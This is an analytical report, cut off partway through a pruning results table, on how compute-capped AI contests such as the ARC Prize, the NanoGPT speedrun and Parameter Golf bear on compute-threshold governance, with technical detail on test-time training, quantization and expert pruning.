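# Low-compute AI competitions, algorithmic progress and the limits of compute governance

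## What compute governance counts and what a capped competition limits

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence by monitoring or restricting computing power, or "compute". Some governments have written rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and some restrict which countries may buy advanced chips. Researchers have also proposed inspecting the data centres where the chips run. These measures rest on the assumption that dangerous or strategically important AI systems take a great deal of compute to build, so that anyone who can monitor or withhold compute can also track or slow their development.

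A few public competitions provide evidence on that assumption. Their organisers limit the computing power, model size or data that an entry may use, and contestants improve whatever they can within the limit. If scores rise while the limit stays the same, a larger allowance cannot be the reason. Either the methods improved, or contestants used something that others had made outside the limit, typically a model that a company trained at great expense. These explanations have very different consequences for policy, and telling them apart requires knowing which compute a contest caps and which it doesn't count.

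### Why policymakers chose compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so two companies cannot use the same one at once, an owner can unplug them, and an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Large clusters are also conspicuous. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial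 plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what runs in it.

Few firms make these chips, which gives governments a small number of places to intervene. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI). Those market shares are some years old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

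This matters mainly because compute has historically had a lot to do with what AI systems can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", smooth curves along which a model's prediction error falls as its developers use more compute for training. Developers have acted on them, and according to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew about 350 million-fold in thirteen years. But the curves only predict error on the training objective, and ability at a particular task can improve suddenly or lag behind. Specialised systems also do impressive things in some domains with far less compute. Training compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and a better one for frontier models (the most capable general models at a given date) than for narrow ones.

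Another reason most proposals focus on training rather than use is that training needs far more hardware. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Authorities who miss the training run would then have to look for copies of a file on ordinary amounts of hardware.

Three policies apply this idea. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required companies above it to notify the government and share their safety-test results. Export controls restrict the sale of chips, and of the equipment for making them, to particular countries. The United States imposed them on China in October 2022, targeting data-centre chips but not consumer products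 such as gaming chips. Monitoring means tracking where AI chips are and what their owners do with them. In the regime Barnett describes, states would gather every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and verify that nobody there was doing a prohibited training run.

### FLOP and the three kinds of compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Totals can reach figures like 10^25. The term is easily confused with "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s", which chip makers use for a rate, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes the total from the rate, and research projects can need very different amounts of each. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design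 behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight modest chips. Testing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required hardware with the speed of about fifty H100s. Legal thresholds apply to the total, while chip controls apply to the rate. Most of the contests below fix a rate and a time, which together cap the total.

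Training compute is the operations spent producing a model's weights, also called parameters: the adjustable numbers that training sets. For language models a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more operations. In some designs only part of the network processes any one token, so only the active parameters count, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) states the relation that way. The NanoGPT speedrun, one of the contests below, began with a model of 124 million parameters. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's own description,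 gives ten billion tokens for the standard training script. That makes 6 × (1.24 × 10^8) × 10^10, or about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Run-time compute is the number of operations a finished system performs when it works on a task. By the same count, it comes to roughly two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. It also includes any training the system does on the task during the test, which is substantial in some contests. In test-time training, a program updates the model's weights on a puzzle's worked examples before it answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with the top scores in two successive years. Although this is training, it falls under a run-time cap because it happens during the timed test.

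Development compute is all the compute used before the final run, including experiments, data generation and failed attempts. It is the hardest of the three to measure. Barnett estimated the compute behind 36 innovations in language-model training, but relied on experiments that researchers chose to publish, so the estimates are a lower bound. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is a rare disclosure of development compute. Over two weeks, the company had AI coding agents look for ways to cut the number of training steps in one track of the speedrun. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or 1.4 chip-hours per run. The whole search used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as an average run, but only the final run appears on a leaderboard.

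### Algorithmic progress, cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Sanderson and colleagues express the effect of a single innovation as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute a baseline model needs divided by the compute a more efficient model needs to perform equally well. In the speedrun, for example, an early improved version matched the target after 2.67 billion tokens, while the standard script used ten billion with the same number of parameters. By the formula above, compute fell from 7.4 × 10^18 to 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP, a gain of about 3.7.

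Comparisons between frontier models are harder to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier and performed similarly. The gap could reflect long-standing differences between the two companies' methods rather than a fivefold gain in the field's efficiency in a month.

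Algorithmic progress is easy to confuse with two other trends that also put more capability within reach. Chips get cheaper for the same speed, and developers spend more money. Training compute is the number of operations performed, so its 350 million-fold growth comes from these two trends and not from better algorithms. The price-performance of GPUs doubled only every two to two and a half years, which compounds to a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over thirteen years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the faster growth in compute to larger clusters and the investment that paid for them. Better algorithms add further capability by letting developers achieve more with a given number of operations.

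Cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken a compute threshold in different ways. When chips get cheaper, a threshold written in FLOP covers the same models as before, but more developers can afford to cross it. When algorithms improve, developers can reach a capability with less compute than the threshold, even if it used to require more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses improvement rates of about 1.3 times a year for hardware and 3 times for algorithms. At the algorithmic rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. The price of using AI models has also fallen steeply, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the fall to thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms and cheaper hardware, so the drop in price overstates the gain in efficiency.

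Some algorithmic improvements produce scale-dependent gains, which change in size with the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may consist of such gains, driven more by growing compute budgets than by a steady stream of new ideas. In small-scale experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, methods that improve large models made small ones worse. A contest that trains small models could therefore miss the methods that matter most at the frontier, and its winning methods may not work at larger scale.

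### What each contest caps

The ARC Prize sets puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of a transformation, infers the rule, and must then produce the exact output grid for a new input. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark run each program without internet access for at most twelve hours on four NVIDIA L4s, small chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. One run covers all 240 hidden tasks. In 2025, ARC Prize doubled the compute allowed from the year before and valued it at about $50.

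The ban on internet access excludes commercial models that run on their owners' servers (ARC Prize 2026 rules). Entrants can still use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the permitted chips.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad works in much the same way but uses competition mathematics. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* recounts that teams in the second contest submitted a model to the Kaggle platform and waited five hours to learn how it had done on 50 problems.

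In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants do the training themselves. They compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the shortest time on a fixed set of eight H100s. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants had cut the time from an initial 45 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds by late 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

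Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran, instead fixed the time and scored the loss. The official terms allowed ten minutes on eight H100s and a file of at most 16 megabytes for both the weights and the training code. Contestants could use any hardware outside the final run, according to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that a cloud company sponsored $1,000,000 of compute for them.

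BabyLM limits the data for training a language model to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, which the organisers regard as a human-sized amount. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) describes a ceiling of ten passes over the training data as a compute limitation, but it limits compute only loosely because entrants can still train larger models. Training on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP for a model with 100 million parameters and a hundred times as much for one with ten billion. BabyLM also lets entrants use feedback from a teacher model, so they benefit from compute used earlier to train it.

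| Contest | What the rules fix | What the cap limits | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize (ARC-AGI-2, 2026) | Four L4 chips, twelve hours, no internet | Run-time compute | Share of hidden test grids answered correctly |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad (second contest) | A session of about five hours on Kaggle for 50 problems | Run-time compute | Problems solved |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Eight H100 chips and a target loss of 3.28 | Hardware; training compute falls as the record falls | Shortest training time |
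| Parameter Golf | 16 megabytes, ten minutes on eight H100 chips, fixed dataset | Model size and training time | Lowest loss on unseen text |
| BabyLM | 100 million or 10 million words, at most ten passes | Training data, and compute only indirectly | Results on language tests |

No row of the table limits development compute.

### Contest budgets beside the legal lines

The chip specifications give an upper bound on these budgets in FLOP, the measure that legislators use. NVIDIA advertises the L4 at 242 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which many of the weights are zero. Without sparsity, the rate halves to 121 trillion. Four chips running at full speed for twelve hours (43,200 seconds) could then perform 4 × 1.21 × 10^14 × 43,200 operations, or about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.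 Coarser 8-bit arithmetic would double that.

NVIDIA's H100 sheet carries the same footnote, so its figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second falls to about 990 trillion. A speedrun entry that finishes in 86 seconds on eight of these chips can use at most about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. A Parameter Golf run that takes the full ten minutes can use at most about 5 × 10^18 FLOP.

The European Union sets its legal threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the American order sets its at 10^26. The EU threshold is nearly 500,000 times the compute of an ARC Prize session and about 15 million times that of the 86-second run. Four L4s running at full speed would need about 650 years to perform 10^25 operations.

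On their own, such ratios are weak evidence that the thresholds measure the wrong thing. The speedrun ratio compares training compute with training compute, but the resulting model is only about as good as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and legislators did not have such models in mind. The ratios for the ARC Prize and the Mathematical Olympiad compare run-time compute with training compute, and a large gap is expected there because running any model once takes far less compute than training it.

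The real gap between training compute and contest compute is wider than the ceiling implies. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, can write about 21 million tokens in the permitted twelve hours. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that is about 10^18 FLOP, a twentieth of the chips' theoretical maximum, probably because they spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. If the developers of such a model trained it on ten trillion tokens, an assumed figure, they used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP before the contest began, nearly 80,000 times the session's theoretical maximum.

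## ARC Prize 2024 and 2025: small models on a budget of about fifty dollars

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than how much it has already learned. Solving the puzzles requires only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, without language or facts about the world. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation ran contests on them in 2024 and 2025 through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

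### The puzzles and the test sets

Each puzzle, or task, has a few demonstration pairs (typically three) and one or more test inputs. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. The dataset *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* includes an easy task with grids of three rows. One of its demonstrations and its test look like this:

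| Demonstration input | Demonstration output | Test input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 9 2 | 0 0 0 | 4 4 4 | 5 5 5 |
| 4 4 4 | 5 5 5 | 3 2 3 | 0 0 0 |
| 9 9 9 | 5 5 5 | 8 8 8 | 5 5 5 |

A row of a single colour turns into 5s, and a mixed row turns into 0s. A solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong. This task comes from the original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. Chollet and colleagues report that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each of its tasks.

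The organisers publish some tasks with their answers and keep others hidden. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, which researchers use to test programs on their own machines. A further 120 tasks are semi-private and are used for the scores on the live leaderboard. The organisers also test commercial models on these by sending the tasks to the companies' servers, so some may have leaked. The last 120 tasks are private and are used to determine the prizes. ARC-AGI-1 has the same division, with 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 in each hidden set.

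Scores on these sets are not interchangeable. In 2025 the organisers' list of high scores gave the team MindsAI 15.42%, apparently from the live leaderboard, but the team scored 12.64% on the private tasks. Guillermo Barbadillo, who entered alone, fell from 11.94% to 6.53%.

Entries in 2025 had twelve hours offline on four L4 GPUs. The organisers valued the 2024 allowance at about $10. The rise to $50 is steeper than the doubling of compute they describe, but the dollar values are rough. Winners must release their own code under a permissive licence, and any outside code they use must have a licence that allows public sharing. A new rule in 2025 required teams to publish their solutions before learning their official private scores. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 85% at roughly $2.50 a task.

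### 2024: test-time training and the o3 preview

In 2024 entrants had a single P100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private evaluation set nevertheless rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. MindsAI set the record but did not publish its code, so it was not eligible for a prize. The ARChitects published theirs and won with 53.5%.

Both teams relied on test-time training, in which the program uses a puzzle's demonstrations as a small training set. For the task above, it could hide one demonstration's output, have the model predict that output from the other pairs, and adjust the weights to make the correct grid more probable. A handful of pairs is too few to train on, so the program makes more by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them. It must apply the same change to every grid in the task. A quarter turn, for instance,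 converts the rule about rows into a rule about columns, which the model can also train on. After training, the program predicts the output for the test input.

Adjusting billions of weights for every puzzle would take too much memory and time. Teams instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The width of B equals the height of A and is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The ARChitects (2025) used this rank in their second contest and trained for 128 steps on each puzzle, with a different random alteration at every step.

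*ARC Prize 2024* makes a strong case that this training mattered. Among entries in which a language model directly predicted the grids, all the leading ones used it, and none with fixed weights scored above 11%.

Weeks after the 2024 contest, OpenAI let the organisers test a preview of o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) gives the scores for the same two settings on the public evaluation tasks as 82.8% and 91.5%. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks.

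This was far above anything in the contest, but the cost is uncertain because OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale. The first estimates were $6,677 for 400 public tasks in the smaller setting, or about $17 each, and about $3,400 per task in the larger one. In spring 2025 the organisers switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. That raised the estimates to around $200 per task for the smaller setting (Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*) and as much as $30,000 for the larger one (Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*). Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the prize, thought o1-pro was the closer match but called it "still a proxy" in an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

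In December 2025 the organisers revised the figure again, using o3-pro prices. The smaller setting is now listed at $2,680 for 100 semi-private tasks, or about $27 each. The larger setting used 172 times as much compute, which puts it at about $4,600 per task. The amount of computation stayed the same throughout these revisions. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens, so the estimates of $27 and $200 per task imply prices of about $80 and $600 per million tokens. The token count and the factor of 172 are therefore better than any of the dollar figures for comparing compute across systems.

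The o3 later released to customers was also a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium, about what the ARChitects had scored on a P100 the previous autumn, though on a different hidden set. Neither setting passed 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2024 contest methods also scored in the low single digits there, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025).

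### NVARC, step by step

In 2025, the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, and 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, came first with 24.03% on the private tasks. The ARChitects followed with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%, and no other team scored above 7%. The organisers put the cost at $0.20 per task, which is roughly $50 divided by the 240 hidden tasks. This covers only the twelve-hour run and excludes anything spent beforehand.

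NVARC did much of its work before the run. NVIDIA explains that long written reasoning like o3's would not have fit in the time limit, so the team moved the reasoning into the preparation of training data. It used a series of increasingly strong open-weight models to invent new puzzles in stages. The team's code release, *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* (Sorokin and Puget, 2025), lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered versions, or about 31 for each original.

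NVARC fine-tuned a version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, on the synthetic puzzles and some older collections. The model had at most 4 billion parameters and learned to write the answer grid directly, without intermediate reasoning. The team chose this small size, which the rules did not require, and in 2026 entrants fit far larger models onto the same four chips.

During the run, the program trained the model again on each puzzle's demonstrations, using LoRA with a rank of 256. It then searched for good candidate answers, following the ARChitects' design from 2024. The model produces a grid one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the chosen tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the grid so far. A depth-first search follows one continuation as far as it can, backs up, and tries the next, dropping any branch whose probability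 falls below a cutoff. This finds every complete grid above the cutoff and, unlike random sampling, doesn't generate the same one repeatedly.

The cutoff depends on how much searching the chips can do in twelve hours. In their own 2025 work, the ARChitects made the search about 4.7 times faster by guessing 16 to 32 tokens at once and then checking them. They used the time saved to lower the cutoff from 17% to 7%, so the search could find more candidate grids within the same time limit. The probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, so at most five grids can exceed 17%, while as many as fourteen can exceed 7%.

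Finally, the program ranks the candidates. It rotates, reflects or recolours the whole puzzle together with a candidate answer, and computes how probable the model finds the answer in each view. The score is the product across views:

score(c) = p₁(c) × p₂(c) × … × pₖ(c)

Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 in two views, and another has 0.3 in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.03 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite the first's 0.6 in one view. A correct answer should stay probable however the puzzle is turned, while a mistake often depends on the order in which the model reads the cells. The two highest-ranked candidates become the two permitted attempts.

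NVARC's full entry also included an improved Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller kind of network that the next part describes. The language model probably accounted for most of the entry's score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives NVARC's reported 2025 score on hidden tasks, apparently the semi-private ones, as 27.64%, and found that the team's released 4-billion-parameter model averages 28.96% by itself. Scores from identical runs of that model have a standard deviation of about two points, which is small compared with NVARC's lead of seven and a half points.

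The synthetic puzzles may explain that lead, but the evidence is at best suggestive because the two entries also differed in other ways. The ARChitects tried synthetic data too, but only about one in every 50 to 100 of their generated puzzles was any good, and a set of 150 did not help enough to continue. They had also switched to a diffusion model, which fills in all the cells of a grid together and then repeatedly revises them, and they found their most useful trick for it only five days before the deadline.

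### Networks without web-scale pretraining

NVARC benefited greatly from starting with Qwen3, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text. Several researchers in 2025 instead started with random weights and trained only on ARC puzzles, and in one case only on the puzzle being solved.

The best known of these networks is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which won the contest's first prize for papers. It has 7 million parameters. TRM starts with the question x, a first guess at the answer y, and a block of working memory z, and applies one small network over and over:

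z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

The first line updates the working memory using the question and the current answer. The second uses the working memory to revise the answer. TRM repeats this cycle for up to sixteen improvement steps, so it can correct an early mistake in the grid. On the public evaluation tasks, it scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM has only seven million parameters, but training it takes a lot of compute for its size. McGovern puts the training time at about 48 hours on four H100s, some 32 times the compute the contest allows. At the H100's top 16-bit speed, that is at most about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The standard NanoGPT speedrun script needs about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train a model almost eighteen times as large. TRM needs more because it applies its weights many times per example and trains on the same puzzles for a very long time.

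To enter TRM in the contest, McGovern did most of the training outside the compute cap. He trained the network on 1,280 public tasks beforehand and used the permitted twelve hours to fine-tune it on the hidden tasks' demonstrations. The network scored 10% on the public evaluation tasks after the initial training, and the contest version scored 6.67% on the semi-private ones. Training for twice as long on more data lowered the score to 4.25%.

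CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, does no training before the test. For each puzzle, it creates a new 76,000-parameter network with random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a gaming card. It scores 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

The method comes from data compression. The network turns a random input z into all of the puzzle's grids, including the missing answer, and training tries to make this total as small as possible:

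description length = bits for the weights + bits for z + bits to correct errors in the known grids

The sum excludes the missing grid. A network that captured the rule common to the known grids could have a shorter description than one that memorised each grid separately, and it would tend to apply the rule to the missing grid too. The program saves the answers that come up during training and submits the most frequent ones.

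Liao and Gu did build some knowledge of the puzzles into the network's design. Rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the output in the same way, so the network does not have to learn those symmetries. Its abilities depend heavily on such design choices. It can fill in missing regions, crop a picture and join dots with lines, but it cannot count, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times.

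*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, by Hu, Cy and colleagues, treats the puzzles as pictures. Their network, Vision ARC, has 18 million parameters and a standard image-recognition design. They placed each grid at a random position and scale on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and trained the network to turn input pictures into output pictures. They trained it on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and extra examples of the same rules, then used test-time training on each new puzzle for about 70 seconds on one GPU. The network scored 54.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Combining it with a second network raised the scores to 60.4% and 11.1%. The average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-1.

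Hu and colleagues also tested what contributed to the score. Without the earlier training on other puzzles, it fell from 54.5% to 26.4%, so that training accounted for roughly half of the performance. Training on all the test puzzles together instead of one by one lowered the score by about ten points, perhaps because the network lost more of what it had learned earlier. A version with 66 million parameters did slightly worse than the one with 18 million, so adding parameters did not help here without more or better data.

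### What drives the recursive models' scores

There are good reasons to doubt that recursion is the main cause of TRM's performance, although Chollet and colleagues present the model as evidence that very small networks can do well given the right kind of recursive reasoning. Vision ARC has no recursive loop and beats TRM by about ten points on ARC-AGI-1. The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small transformer, also without a loop, that matches TRM on the same public tasks. Training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, and the 67 cents covers both training and answering the tasks. The transformer scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

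The post's author removed parts of the transformer to see which ones mattered. When the model received positions as a single sequence instead of in three dimensions, its score fell to 24%. Removing the task embedding, a list of trainable numbers that identifies each puzzle, had the same effect. A plain version of Vision ARC scored 26.8%, and giving it positions in two dimensions raised its score to 43.0%. Two quite different models thus gained a lot from a sensible representation of the grid. These results show that a loop is unnecessary for a score in the mid-forties, though it may still help TRM. The direct test would be to remove the loop from TRM and spend the same compute on training.

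According to the same post, the figure of 7 million parameters is misleading because TRM also trains more than 100 million embedding weights. That count is plausible given the set-up McGovern describes, in which each task, and each altered version of it, has its own embedding. With 1,280 tasks and about 1,000 versions of each, there are about 1.28 million embeddings, and even 100 numbers per embedding would total 128 million. The post's author suspects that the embeddings make the model closer to a lookup table.

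McGovern's experiments complicate that suspicion. If the shared network had learned a general set of operations and the embeddings only selected among them, training a new embedding should have been enough to solve a new puzzle. When he tried this, the model scored close to zero. It made progress only when he also updated the shared weights. Pretraining does speed up learning on new tasks, so the shared network seems to hold something useful, but it also seems to need retraining for each new set of puzzles.

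All of these networks score poorly on ARC-AGI-2, from about 4% to 11%. NVARC reached 24% under harder conditions, with hidden tasks and a strict time limit. Its main advantages were a pretrained language model and a large stock of synthetic puzzles, both produced with compute that the contest did not count.

### Contest entries beside commercial models

NVIDIA announced that its small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. When the contest closed in early November 2025, that was fair. The leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected at the time gave 16% on ARC-AGI-2 to xAI's Grok 4, although a custom program built around Grok 4 had 29.4%. Stronger models came out within weeks, and ARC Prize (2025) had NVARC well behind them by December:

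| System | Tasks | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | Semi-private | 54% | About $30 |

The company Poetiq built a program around Gemini 3 Pro that generates answers, checks them and tries again. This raised the score by 23 points and the cost by a factor of nearly 40. NVARC reached about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's score for an eleventh of the price. By the end of 2025, a small budget could therefore produce a respectable result, but not the best one. NVARC's November lead lasted less than a month.

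The costs in the table are only loosely comparable. NVARC's is what it would cost to rent four chips for half a day, while the others are retail prices, which include the seller's profit and may recover part of the cost of training. The gap in run-time compute could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in price. As the post on the 67-cent transformer points out, a chart of cost per task also leaves out the compute used to train a model, and a developer who spends enough on training can make the test puzzles familiar to the model.

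There is some evidence that the commercial models had been trained on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, using instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model's reasoning still matched digits to the correct ARC colours, which suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues believe this helps such models but cannot say by how much. NVARC deliberately got the same kind of help by training on millions of practice puzzles.

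## ARC Prize 2026: large open models compressed onto four small chips

A year after NVARC won with 24.03%, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, under the same limits of four L4 chips and twelve hours offline. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and Tufa Labs came second, according to the news site Paktechstan's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same score and says Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. The target was again 85%, but the top score would have won the grand prize even if it had been lower, because this was the benchmark's last year in an official contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

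The 2026 contests, including a second one on the newer ARC-AGI-3, drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 submissions, about six times as many of each as in 2025. More attempts at the same hidden tasks raise the best score slightly by luck, but not enough to explain a 67-point increase.

The bigger change was in the models. In 2025, NVARC's small model wrote answer grids without reasoning first. By late 2026, entrants were running much larger reasoning models on the same chips.

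### Fitting the model into 96 gigabytes

Frieder describes a top-ranked entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The entry's best submission scored 87.22% on the live leaderboard's semi-private tasks.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to ten of them. The computer does the arithmetic for only those ten, but it has to store every expert because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

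Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters, while *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, by Nguyen Minh Thang and Trinh Thi Phuong, gives 125 billion. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) shows that both are right. The network has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for any one token, and another 51 billion are in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The model reads only a few entries from these tables at a time, so they can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. The relevant figure for fitting the model onto the chips is therefore 125 billion.

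Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 125 billion weights take 250 gigabytes. Four L4s have 96 gigabytes between them. Quantization closes most of this gap by storing each weight in fewer bits. The version that Nguyen and Trinh ran uses four bits for the experts, which hold nearly all of the parameters. For every group of 128 weights it stores one scale s, and for each weight a small integer q, so that

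w ≈ s × q

Four bits allow at most 16 values of q. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes the integer 3, which the chip converts back to 0.03. At four bits each, the 125 billion weights would take about 63 gigabytes. They actually took roughly 72, mainly because some parts of the network stayed at 8 or 16 bits per weight.

Frieder's team used only three bits for each weight in the experts, so each weight can take one of only eight values. Rounding this coarse can damage a model, so the team added quantization-aware distillation, which trains the compressed model, with the rounding in place, to imitate the original.

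Even when a model fits on the chips, it needs spare memory to run well. As it writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. With all 512 experts in place, Nguyen and Trinh had only about two gigabytes per chip for the cache. A single attempt with 96,000 tokens of reasoning filled about a fifth of the total cache space, and the chips could work on no more than 13 to 19 attempts at once.

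They made room by pruning, which here means deleting whole experts from a finished model. They started from lists that another developer had made with a published method called REAP. It gives expert j a score:

S(j) = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to expert j

Here f(x) is the expert's output, the bars mean its size, and g(x) is the weight the router gives that output. An expert with a low score contributes little even when the router picks it, so deleting it should do little harm.

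Nguyen and Trinh tried several lists on 82 public test inputs, many of them hard, with three attempts at each:

| Experts kept per layer | How the list was chosen | Correct attempts out of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | No pruning | 78 |
| 384 | REAP score | 87 |
| 288 | REAP score | 66 |
| 288 | How often ARC puzzles use the expert | 58 |
| 288 | REAP score, with the least-used experts swapped | 80 |

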